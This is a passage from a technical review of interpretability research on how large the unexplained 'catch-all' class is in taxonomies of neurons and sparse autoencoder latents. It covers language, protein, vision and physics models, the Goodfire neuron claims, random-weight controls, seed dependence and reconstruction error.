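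Some of the classified latents aren't well understood either, because a latent can qualify for the PCA or nullspace class by its geometry alone. The PCA latents lie along a known direction, but Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret them. Removing the direction of one pair of nullspace latents made the model's next-token predictions more certain. Removing some other nullspace latents had almost no effect, and their function is still unknown.

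The size of the catch-all class also varies by layer. At layer 25, near the end of the model, 20 percent of the dense latents are in the alphabet class and 40 percent pass the nullspace test. If few latents fall into both groups, about 40 percent are left for the other four classes and the catch-all class combined.

The taxonomy covers only dense latents, which make up about 0.6 percent of the dictionary at layer 25. The 21 dense alphabet latents are a fifth of the dense latents at that layer, which implies a total of about 105 out of 16,384 latents. Another 93 latents pass the alphabet test but fire too rarely to count as dense, which suggests that some of the taxonomy's classes would also be useful for latents that aren't dense.

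To test whether the unexplained dense latents are just noise from training, Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared again. So the dense latents as a group reflect something in the model, though Sun and colleagues suspect that some individual ones are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

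*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts latents by statistics alone, such as the variety of tokens and positions at which a latent fires. Its four categories are "neuron-pattern", "positional", "other" and "incoherent". Most taxonomies combine the last two into one catch-all class, which holds both latents that follow an unnamed pattern and latents that follow none.

### Latents in protein models

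Protein language models learn to predict hidden amino acids, or *residues*, from the rest of a protein's chain. *InterPLM* (2024) matched the latents of one such model, ESM-2, with concepts from Swiss-Prot, a hand-annotated protein database. Later projects have used similar databases, which gives them thousands of ready-made classes. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained SAEs on protein models partly in the hope of uncovering new biology. A latent that matches nothing in a database may be valuable for this purpose, because it could track a type of site that nobody has discovered yet.

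Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, found that the share of latents with no matching label depended on the kind of label used. They trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on layers of the smallest ESM-2 model and tried several kinds of label on the same latents. Database labels that apply to a whole protein left 43 to 44 percent of the latents unmatched in each of the three layers reported. Database labels for particular stretches of a protein left 58 percent unmatched in layer 2, 39 percent in layer 4 and 32 percent in layer 6.

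They then added labels for short sequence patterns, for position in the chain and for the local shape of the protein's backbone. With all the methods combined, 13 percent of the latents in layer 2 and 5 percent in layer 6 had no label. The shape labels alone accounted for most of the improvement.

The 5 percent covers only latents with no detectable link to any label, and the other 95 percent include an unknown number whose labels explain little. For each latent, Setlur and colleagues shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times and checked whether a label matched the real pattern better than the shuffled ones. They counted a latent as annotated if any label passed this test, after correcting for the large number of tests. But a latent typically fires on only about 1 percent of residues, so a label can pass and still be wrong about most of the places where the latent fires.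 Setlur and colleagues note that significance doesn't measure predictive strength.

*RumiFold* (2026) has a far larger remainder. The project trained a language model to fold proteins, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the model's internal activations, and compared the latents with 562 concepts for single residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. Only 13.7 percent of the latents received a label, which leaves 86 percent unlabeled. Most of the labeled latents detect a protein family or domain by firing on a few residues of each member. As a control, the project applied the same rule to an untrained dictionary, where 1.1 percent of the latents received a label by chance.

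In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook (2026) studied an open model that predicts protein structures. They decided which latents were interpretable without a fixed list of classes. For each latent, they showed a language model five short stretches of protein with certain residues highlighted. In four, the highlighted residues were places where the latent fired. The fifth was an intruder, taken from a place where a different latent fired. If the language model can pick out the intruder, the other four presumably have something visible in common. Guessing would find the intruder 20 percent of the time.

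Of 141 latents, 17 passed the test that the judge be at least 50 percent accurate, leaving a remainder of 88 percent. With the same answers but a weaker criterion, that the judge did significantly better than guessing, 61 passed and the remainder fell to 57 percent. Neither figure applies to the whole dictionary, because the sample came from one layer and from latents that fire fairly rarely. The researchers chose this range of firing rates after an earlier comparison had found nothing.

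The test could also miss meaningful latents, because the judge mostly looked at which amino acid was highlighted. A simple rule that compared only the amino acids passed 16 of the same 17 latents. One latent failed with an accuracy of 42 percent but turned out to be meaningful. The histidines and cysteines it fired on were at annotated zinc-binding sites six times as often as histidines and cysteines in general. Passing also didn't guarantee a correct description. The researchers could check what 16 of the descriptions claimed about a latent's surroundings, such as "at the end of a helix", and five of those claims failed, two of them on very little data.

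An early version of the experiment would have put nearly everything in the catch-all class. The judge could write only 16 tokens per answer, and it scored 17 percent even on 20 control latents known to track a single amino acid. With 512 tokens it scored 97 percent. Jedryszek and Crook noticed the fault only because every latent had scored close to chance. They note that without the controls, the result would have looked like a dictionary of uninterpretable latents.

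*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) provides a similar taxonomy from particle physics. It tested the 1,024 latents of an SAE trained on a model of neutrino detector data, and most matched none of the concepts tested. With so many latents, some will match a concept by chance, so the researchers also discarded matches that other variables could explain. Only a few latents still had a match. The stricter test makes the named classes more trustworthy but also enlarges the catch-all class.

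### Neurons sorted by what happens when they are pushed

The taxonomies discussed so far rely mainly on when a unit fires or which direction it represents. The *Neuron Persona Library* instead sorts neurons by what a model writes when someone interferes with them. It covers all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba.

Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the model's activations, in proportion to how strongly it fires. The researchers added that direction themselves, asked the model "Who are you?" and recorded the reply, then repeated the test with the opposite direction. They started with a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical activation vector in that layer. If the reply was incoherent, they tried shorter vectors, down to 0.5 times the typical length, and kept the longest one that gave a coherent reply. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned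 each reply to a category.

Without a push, the model replied that it was Qwen, an assistant from Alibaba. In 34,220 of the 884,736 pushed replies (3.9 percent), it said it was someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, for example, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies (4.0 percent) were off-topic. The rest included normal replies and replies from an assistant that had changed in some way.

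"Off-topic" is the class most like "other", because its members share only the failure to answer the question. But you can learn very little about a neuron from a normal reply. A neuron that helps with French verbs could easily leave the answer to "Who are you?" unchanged. Most of the 92 percent of replies that are neither personas nor off-topic are therefore uninformative about what each neuron does, even though the library has categories for them. The library is a good catalog of one effect, but it shouldn't be read as a taxonomy of what the neurons are for.

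The categories are also somewhat unstable. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies change when the researchers process the prompts in different batches. Clear personas are more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in reruns with three batch layouts. No person has checked the labels. The pushes may also be much stronger than anything the neuron produces in normal use, so a persona reply shows the direction's effect at that strength and may have little to do with what the neuron normally does.

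### The sizes side by side

| Source | Units sorted | Condition for leaving the remainder | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Typed | InceptionV1 neurons, first layer | Belongs to one of two families | 15% |
| Olah | InceptionV1 neurons, early vision | Covered by the team's analysis | About 20% |
| Olah | InceptionV1 neurons, whole network | Understood "quite well" | About 70% |
| MIT CSAIL | 96 first-layer neurons of an image network | Overlaps a listed concept by 4% | 86% |
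| Sun and colleagues | Dense latents, Gemma 2 2B | Explained by one of six classes | Over 50% |
| Setlur and colleagues | Latents, ESM-2 | Matches a database label for whole proteins | 43–44% |
| Setlur and colleagues | The same latents | Matches a database label for part of a protein | 32–58% |
| Setlur and colleagues | The same latents | Matches a label of any kind | 5–13% |
| *RumiFold* | Latents, protein-folding language model | Matches a Swiss-Prot concept | 86% |
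| Jedryszek and Crook | 141 latents, Boltz-1 | Judge finds the intruder at least half the time | 88% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | The same latents | Judge does better than guessing | 57% |
| *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* | 1,024 latents | Matches a tested concept | Over 50% |
| *Neuron Persona Library* | Replies from pushed Qwen3-8B neurons | Any reply that isn't off-topic | 4% |

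Only Setlur and colleagues' database labels leave remainders between a quarter and a half, and the labels for parts of a protein do so in just two of the three layers. The dense latents of layer 25 may also belong in that range. The remainders for early vision in InceptionV1, Setlur and colleagues' combined labels, and the off-topic replies are below a quarter, and all the others in the table are above a half. A quarter to a half is therefore a moderate assumption about how much a feature taxonomy leaves out, and several recent taxonomies leave out far more.

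Averaging the column would be meaningless. The two Boltz-1 figures differ by 31 points for the same latents and answers, and the ESM-2 figures range from 5 to 58 percent within one study. Some rows leave out units that had no match on a list, others leave out those that a judge found confusing, and the figure for all of InceptionV1 includes neurons that few people had looked at.

### A percentage of what?

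All the figures above except the last are shares of units, with each neuron or latent counted once. Such shares are ambiguous for SAEs, because many latents are *dead*, meaning they almost never fire. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) cites a dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive. If researchers classified 9 million of the live latents, the unclassified share would be 25 percent of the live latents but 74 percent of the whole dictionary.

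The same problem affects *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), which labels 5,595 live latents in ESMFold, another model that predicts protein structures. The latents come from five dictionaries of 8,192 entries each, so the labels cover 14 percent of the 40,960 entries. They could cover a much larger share of the live latents, depending on how many entries are dead.

Counting each live latent once also gives the same weight to a latent that fires on every second token and one that fires once in a million tokens. In an invented dictionary of 1,000 live latents, 600 are classified, and each of these fires on 1 percent of tokens. The other 400 are unclassified. Of these, 390 are rare and each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens, while 10 are dense and each fire on 60 percent.

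Each group's firings per token equal the number of latents in it times how often each one fires. The classified latents contribute 600 × 0.01, or 6 firings. Among the unclassified latents, the rare ones contribute 0.39 and the dense ones 6, so together they account for 6.39 of the 12.39 firings, or 52 percent.

To get shares of variance, suppose every latent is either off or on at strength 1, and all their directions are at right angles. A latent that fires on a fraction p of tokens then contributes p × (1 − p) to the variance of the reconstruction. A latent that is on most of the time contributes less than its number of firings suggests, because its value changes less. Finally, suppose each firing of a classified or rare latent changes the model's output by one unit, while each firing of a dense latent changes it by only 0.1, as it might if the dense latents lay in directions that have little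 effect in the final step.

| Group | Latents | Firings per token | Variance | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | 600 | 6.00 | 5.94 | 6.00 |
| Unclassified, rare | 390 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Unclassified, dense | 10 | 6.00 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| **Unclassified share** | **40%** | **52%** | **32%** | **14%** |

All four percentages describe the same catch-all class. Explaining the 10 dense latents would reduce the class's share of latents only from 40 to 39 percent, but its share of firings would drop from 52 to 3 percent. Explaining the 390 rare latents instead would reduce its share of latents to 1 percent, but it would still account for 48 percent of firings.

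A small share of latents can account for a much larger share of firings. In Gemma 2 2B, about 105 dense latents at layer 25 each fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, so together they produce at least ten firings per token on average. In a dictionary where 70 latents fire on a typical token, these 0.6 percent of the latents would produce at least 15 percent of all firings. Many of them also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so two latents cover the two ends of one line. Counting lines instead of latents would give yet another total.

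The SAE for *RumiFold* reproduces 91 percent of the variance in the activations it was trained on, although 86 percent of its latents have no label. The 91 percent measures how well the dictionary as a whole reproduces the activations, which it can do even if nobody understands its latents. The remaining 9 percent of the variance is reconstruction error, which belongs to no latent and so appears in no class.

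Effect on output is probably the most useful denominator for anyone worried about what a model will do, but it is the hardest to measure. Real effects don't add up as neatly as in the example. Two latents may do the same job, as some pairs of genes do in the minimal cell, so removing one at a time would miss their effect. The result also depends on the prompts, since a neuron that makes no difference to the answer to "Who are you?" might matter a lot for a question about chemistry.

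## Does the size of the catch-all class describe the network or the tools?

Between 2023 and 2026, estimates of the share of neurons that researchers cannot explain fell from at least half to a few percent. Newer networks may be easier to understand, but better tools, a more lenient standard or a change in what researchers count could also explain the fall. DSM-5, for example, moved many patients out of the residual class for eating disorders, although no one had learned anything new about those patients.

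### Two estimates from 2023

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer language model. The rater scored each neuron from 0 to 14, where 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median neuron scored 0, so at least half of the neurons got that score.

In the same year, a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI produced automated descriptions of a language model's neurons and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

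The two projects set different standards. A rater who noticed that a neuron often fires on legal language would have a hypothesis and could award some points. But "legal language" might predict the neuron's activations too poorly to pass OpenAI's test. So although 1.7 percent of neurons passed, a rater might have been able to partly explain some of the other 98.3 percent.

### What the 90 percent refers to

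Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron *poles* have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many recent language models, a neuron calculates two numbers and multiplies them to get its activation. One acts as a gate that keeps the activation near zero most of the time. The other can have either sign, so when the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or negative. The neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so the two poles push the model in opposite directions.

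Suppose a neuron activates strongly in the positive direction on recipes and strongly in the negative direction on chess. It is polysemantic if whole neurons are being classified, but its positive and negative poles each have a single job. If 10 percent of poles lack a single main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, of neurons have at least one such pole. By the same calculation, if nobody understands 3 percent of poles, about 6 percent of neurons have at least one pole that nobody understands.

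Counting poles does not make the comparison with 2023 unfair, though, because activations in those older models never went far below zero, so each neuron had only one pole worth counting. The 90 percent is misleading when someone repeats it as a share of neurons.

The figure also depends on how far down the range of activations a researcher looks. A neuron that fires strongly on the *Titanic* fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata finds that including weak activations mostly adds related topics and seldom makes a neuron incomprehensible. Researchers must also judge whether two topics count as one job, as when a neuron responds to similar idioms in two languages.

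Tools can make a neuron look less coherent than it is. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it often fired just before the word "boat". The tool had covered only the text before each firing, so it didn't show this pattern. Cammarata warns against treating the 90 percent as precise, and says he included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

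The largest question of standards is how to classify neurons that show what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but someone who had watched it develop would see a single function extended to related inputs.

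Biologists face a similar choice between grouping organisms by ancestry and grouping them by appearance. A shared origin is a good reason to keep "iy" and "do it yourself" together, and it suggests that the network didn't combine them arbitrarily. But someone who wants to predict when the neuron will fire still needs a list of the different inputs it responds to, because the origin alone isn't enough to identify them.

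The essay drew both enthusiastic and critical replies. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a top model's workings that anyone understands at below 0.01 percent. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Researchers could label nine in ten of a model's parts and still know very little about how the model produces a given result.

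### Retraining InceptionV1

The clearest evidence that the network itself matters comes from InceptionV1, the image network whose early neurons Olah's team sorted into families in 2020. Researchers who first studied its last layer found almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He judged 99 to 100 percent of the retrained network's last-layer neurons to be easily interpretable.

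This before-and-after comparison is weak by itself because the tools improved too. But Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers are still messy when he examines them today. Better tools alone therefore cannot explain why the newer network, which has a different architecture, is so much easier to read. A blind rating, like the one Kim and colleagues used for vision transformers, would guard against a rater who expects the newer network to look cleaner.

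Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller versions responded to broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large version had separate neurons for specific cars. This result differs from what *superposition* predicts. Superposition is the idea that features have to share neurons because there are too few neurons, so smaller versions should have more neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of features.

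Researchers have moved some neurons out of the catch-all class without retraining the network. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long cited it as an example of an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have. The neuron has not changed, so this change in the count reflects how researchers interpret it.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination. He now reports that no later neuron does, and he knows of no other published circuit of the kind they had assumed. This removes a well-known example of superposition, but it is weaker evidence about other networks than a study of how their neurons work would be.

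### Goodfire's tests on a language model

Three weeks after the news report on the essay, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them.

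They first tested how many neuron activations the model needs. At each step, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Next, they traced which earlier parts of the model made each neuron fire and which later parts used its output. They grouped firings with similar connections into *modes*. This counts two topics as one job if the network handles them the same way, and it separates firings that look alike but do different jobs. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were still polysemantic, including one that fires on Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

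Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model used these descriptions to tell random text from passages where a neuron fires, and was right 95 percent of the time. This is a fairly easy test for a neuron with a narrow topic. The description "Colorado" alone would separate most of that neuron's passages from random ones, even if it left out the tornadoes or didn't distinguish Colorado from Utah.

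In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations simulated from the neuron's description. These undid 73 percent of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. The simulation covered strong activations, so the result does not show that 73 percent of the neuron is understood. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

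These tests check much more than whether a person recognizes a theme. They also change the standard, because a neuron can pass them even if its weak firings have no explanation. That seems reasonable if the weak firings contribute little, as the first test suggests. But that test measured average loss, and a small average rise could hide larger failures on a few kinds of text.

### What a neuron adds

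Another way to shrink the catch-all class is to classify neurons by their effect on the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on the author of the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but in both contexts the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

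Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, so it can't be compared with the 2 to 4 percent of poles that Cammarata doesn't yet understand. The finding is also compatible with a neuron firing in many unrelated contexts, as long as its contribution in each context makes sense. A researcher who wants to know what text activates a neuron would still have trouble with "John".

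To read a neuron's contribution, they used the *J-lens*, which translates a direction inside the model into the words it makes more likely. The lens uses Jacobians, tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and that the lens sometimes produces spurious words. Such noise could hide a second concept or create one that isn't there, so it is unclear whether it would raise or lower the 1 percent figure.

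Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they try using neurons in safety work.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. Two of her reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more. If she is right, researchers could explain nearly all the neurons in a model and still find large catch-all classes among SAE latents trained on its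 residual stream.

Some evidence supports working with neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE latents do. This removes one advantage of SAEs, although a short list of neurons is useful only if someone can interpret those neurons.

### How many neurons, and on which texts?

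Goodfire's figure of 92.2 percent comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
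|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons in use on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. If 3 percent of the neurons in use were unexplained in both models, the smallest would use about 420 unexplained neurons on each token and the largest about 8,600. The catch-all class can therefore stay at the same percentage while the number of unexplained neurons used on each token grows about twentyfold.

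The group also found that Goodfire's test had left one expert untouched, a shared one that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 percent of them were enough to keep the model within the same limit. This is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure of 7.8 percent.

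They also found that the neurons in an expert looked unusually selective in two mixture-of-experts models, but only on the tokens that the router sent to that expert. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting itself produced much of the apparent selectivity. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

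The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones: new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behavior, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on these. Expecting it to hold assumes that the untested firings are missing at random, but the cases people worry about most are probably unlike ordinary text.

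None of this refutes the 90 percent estimate, because sparsity is a different property from having a single function. inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test the estimate.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a tool gives good labels to a network that has learned nothing, its labels can't be evidence of what training produced. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the latent had fired on those tokens.

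In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. In the smallest, they scored lower for the random copies. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model, so someone who checked only small models could have wrongly concluded that larger ones would show the same difference.

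As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that "dog" had no consistent representation. The scores fell almost to chance, which suggests why the random copies did well. Even with random weights, a network usually turns "dog" into similar activations each time, and an SAE can learn a latent for the word. A label such as "the word *dog*" is then accurate, but it describes the text more than anything the network has learned.

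Someone who sorted latents by these scores could therefore find catch-all classes of similar size in a trained model and a random one, in which case the size would reveal little about training. The protein project *RumiFold* ran a different control, using an untrained dictionary on a trained model. This control detects labels that match by luck, but it would not detect labels that reflect patterns already in the input.

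Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that average scores did not show. In later layers of the trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens, while those of the random copies stayed simple. The researchers do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Tests that switch neurons off are less vulnerable to the problem, because a random network's predictions are already so poor that switching neurons off can hardly worsen them.

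### Latents that appear in only one dictionary

An SAE starts training with random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, once comparing the directions that make latents fire and once comparing the directions latents add to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison.

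Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42 percent of their latents. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions. The catch-all class of a dictionary therefore probably contains a disproportionate share of latents that would not appear if the SAE were trained with another seed, so two research teams could report catch-all classes of the same size with largely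 different contents.

The overlap depends on how researchers build the SAE. Longer training increases it, and adding latents reduces it. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller SAEs of another type and found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

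Neurons have an advantage here because they are part of the model. Two teams that study Qwen3-32B will classify the same neurons, even if they disagree about what the neurons do.

### Curve detectors between the neurons

An SAE can also help explain neurons that people could not interpret. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton reexamines a neuron in the network's second layer that Olah's team had been unable to categorize. The SAE split it into latents for brightness changes at various angles, color contrasts, and more complex edge-like patterns.

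Curve detectors are probably the best-studied neurons in the network. Each responds most strongly to curves facing a certain direction, and some directions had no neuron. The SAE found latents for several of these missing directions, but this doesn't show whether the network has separate detectors for them. The network may store the extra detectors across several neurons, as expected under superposition. Alternatively, a curve facing between two neurons' directions could weakly activate both, and an SAE with many more latents than neurons might turn that combination into a separate latent.

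Another neuron responds to curves facing two very different directions. The SAE split it into three latents, one for each curve and one for both. When Gorton trained more SAEs with stronger pressure to keep activations sparse, the double-curve latent weakened and the single-curve latents strengthened. Whether "double curve" belongs in the taxonomy therefore depends partly on an SAE training setting, even though InceptionV1 stayed the same. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples, but doesn't count how many unexplained neurons an SAE can explain.

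### Separating the causes

Some comparisons change only one or two things at a time, which makes their results easier to interpret than the overall fall since 2023.

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of InceptionV1, original and improved architecture | The network | From almost no easily interpretable neurons to 99–100% |
| The cat-and-car neuron, before and after Cammarata's second look | The interpretation | An apparent mixture became a V-shape detector |
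| An uncategorized InceptionV1 neuron, before and after an SAE | The tool and the unit | One unexplained neuron became several named latents |
| Boltz-1 latents with two pass marks | The standard | The remainder fell from 88% to 57% |
| The "John" neuron, by when it fires and by what it adds | The property classified | Two unrelated topics became one name |
| The one-layer model of 2023 and Qwen3-32B | The network, tools and standard | From at least half without a hypothesis to 2–4% of poles not understood |

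In the last layer of InceptionV1, the size of the catch-all class mostly reflected the network. In the Boltz-1 figures it reflected the tools, since only the pass mark changed. The language models fall somewhere between the two, but the published estimates don't show where.

A looser definition of "understood" is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Even if the catch-all class included every pole without a single main job, it would be about 10 percent in Qwen3-32B, well below the half or more that received no points in 2023. But that 10 percent depends on Cammarata's judgment of what counts as one job, and on tools that nobody had in 2023.

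Researchers could separate these effects by scoring Qwen3-32B on the 2023 rubric and examining the old one-layer model with the new tools. If the old model's neurons turned out mostly clear, the tools would explain much of the difference. If they stayed obscure while Qwen3-32B scored well on the old rubric, the difference would come mainly from the networks.

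## What does a feature taxonomy miss besides its catch-all class?

A taxonomy of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents can classify only the latents that the SAE has. Cause-of-death statistics have the same limit, since a death that nobody registered doesn't get even a garbage code. The size of a feature taxonomy's catch-all class therefore doesn't reflect the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reproduce, the many features for which it has no latent, or the cases where some well-labeled latents don't activate even though their labels apply.

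### Reconstruction error

An SAE divides each activation x into two parts:

x = SAE(x) + e(x)

Here SAE(x) is the SAE's output and e(x) is the reconstruction error. A taxonomy of latents leaves out this error, which some researchers call "dark matter".

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) tested how much of an SAE's error a linear formula can predict from the activation x. If an SAE has not learned a feature, its error includes that feature's direction multiplied by its strength, and a linear formula can often predict the strength from x. Predictable error therefore suggests features that a better SAE could still learn. They fitted the formula on 150,000 activations and checked it on 97,000 others, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The formula's prediction is the linear part of the error, and the rest is the nonlinear part.

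Depending on the SAE, the formula explained 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the error, which Engels and colleagues summarize as about half. It predicted the error's size better than its direction, explaining 70 to 95 percent of the variation in size. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against reading "about half" as half of the total error, because the figure averages over coordinates that vary by different amounts.

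Adding latents mainly reduces the linear part of the unexplained variance. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents firing per token, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as 0.186 + 2.708 × W^−0.317, where W is the number of latents. The nonlinear part stayed near 0.122 at every size. These two fits give the following breakdown.

| Latents in the SAE | Variance unexplained | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
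|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

A dictionary 64 times as large thus halves the linear part but doesn't change the nonlinear part. The last row assumes that the trend continues far beyond any SAE tested, so it doesn't prove that 18.6 percent is out of reach for every method. In some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat as the SAEs grew.

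The nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data worse, and its latents were about 5 points less interpretable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) is consistent with this. It found that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs, and that this error had less linear structure.

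Engels and colleagues found that leaving out either part of the error worsens the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are not spread evenly over the text. This evidence is against the missing-at-random assumption that the missing part resembles the reconstructed part.

A high reconstruction score can hide a large error. In many language models, a few very large values put most of the variance along a single direction, which SAEs reproduce almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction holds 97 percent of the variance in the middle of GPT-2. Their SAE missed about 14 percent of the remaining variance, but this was only 0.4 percent of the total, so the score was still 99.6 percent of variance explained. For Qwen-2.5-7B,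 the score was 99.96 percent, although the SAE missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error outside it by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 percent in the other models tested.

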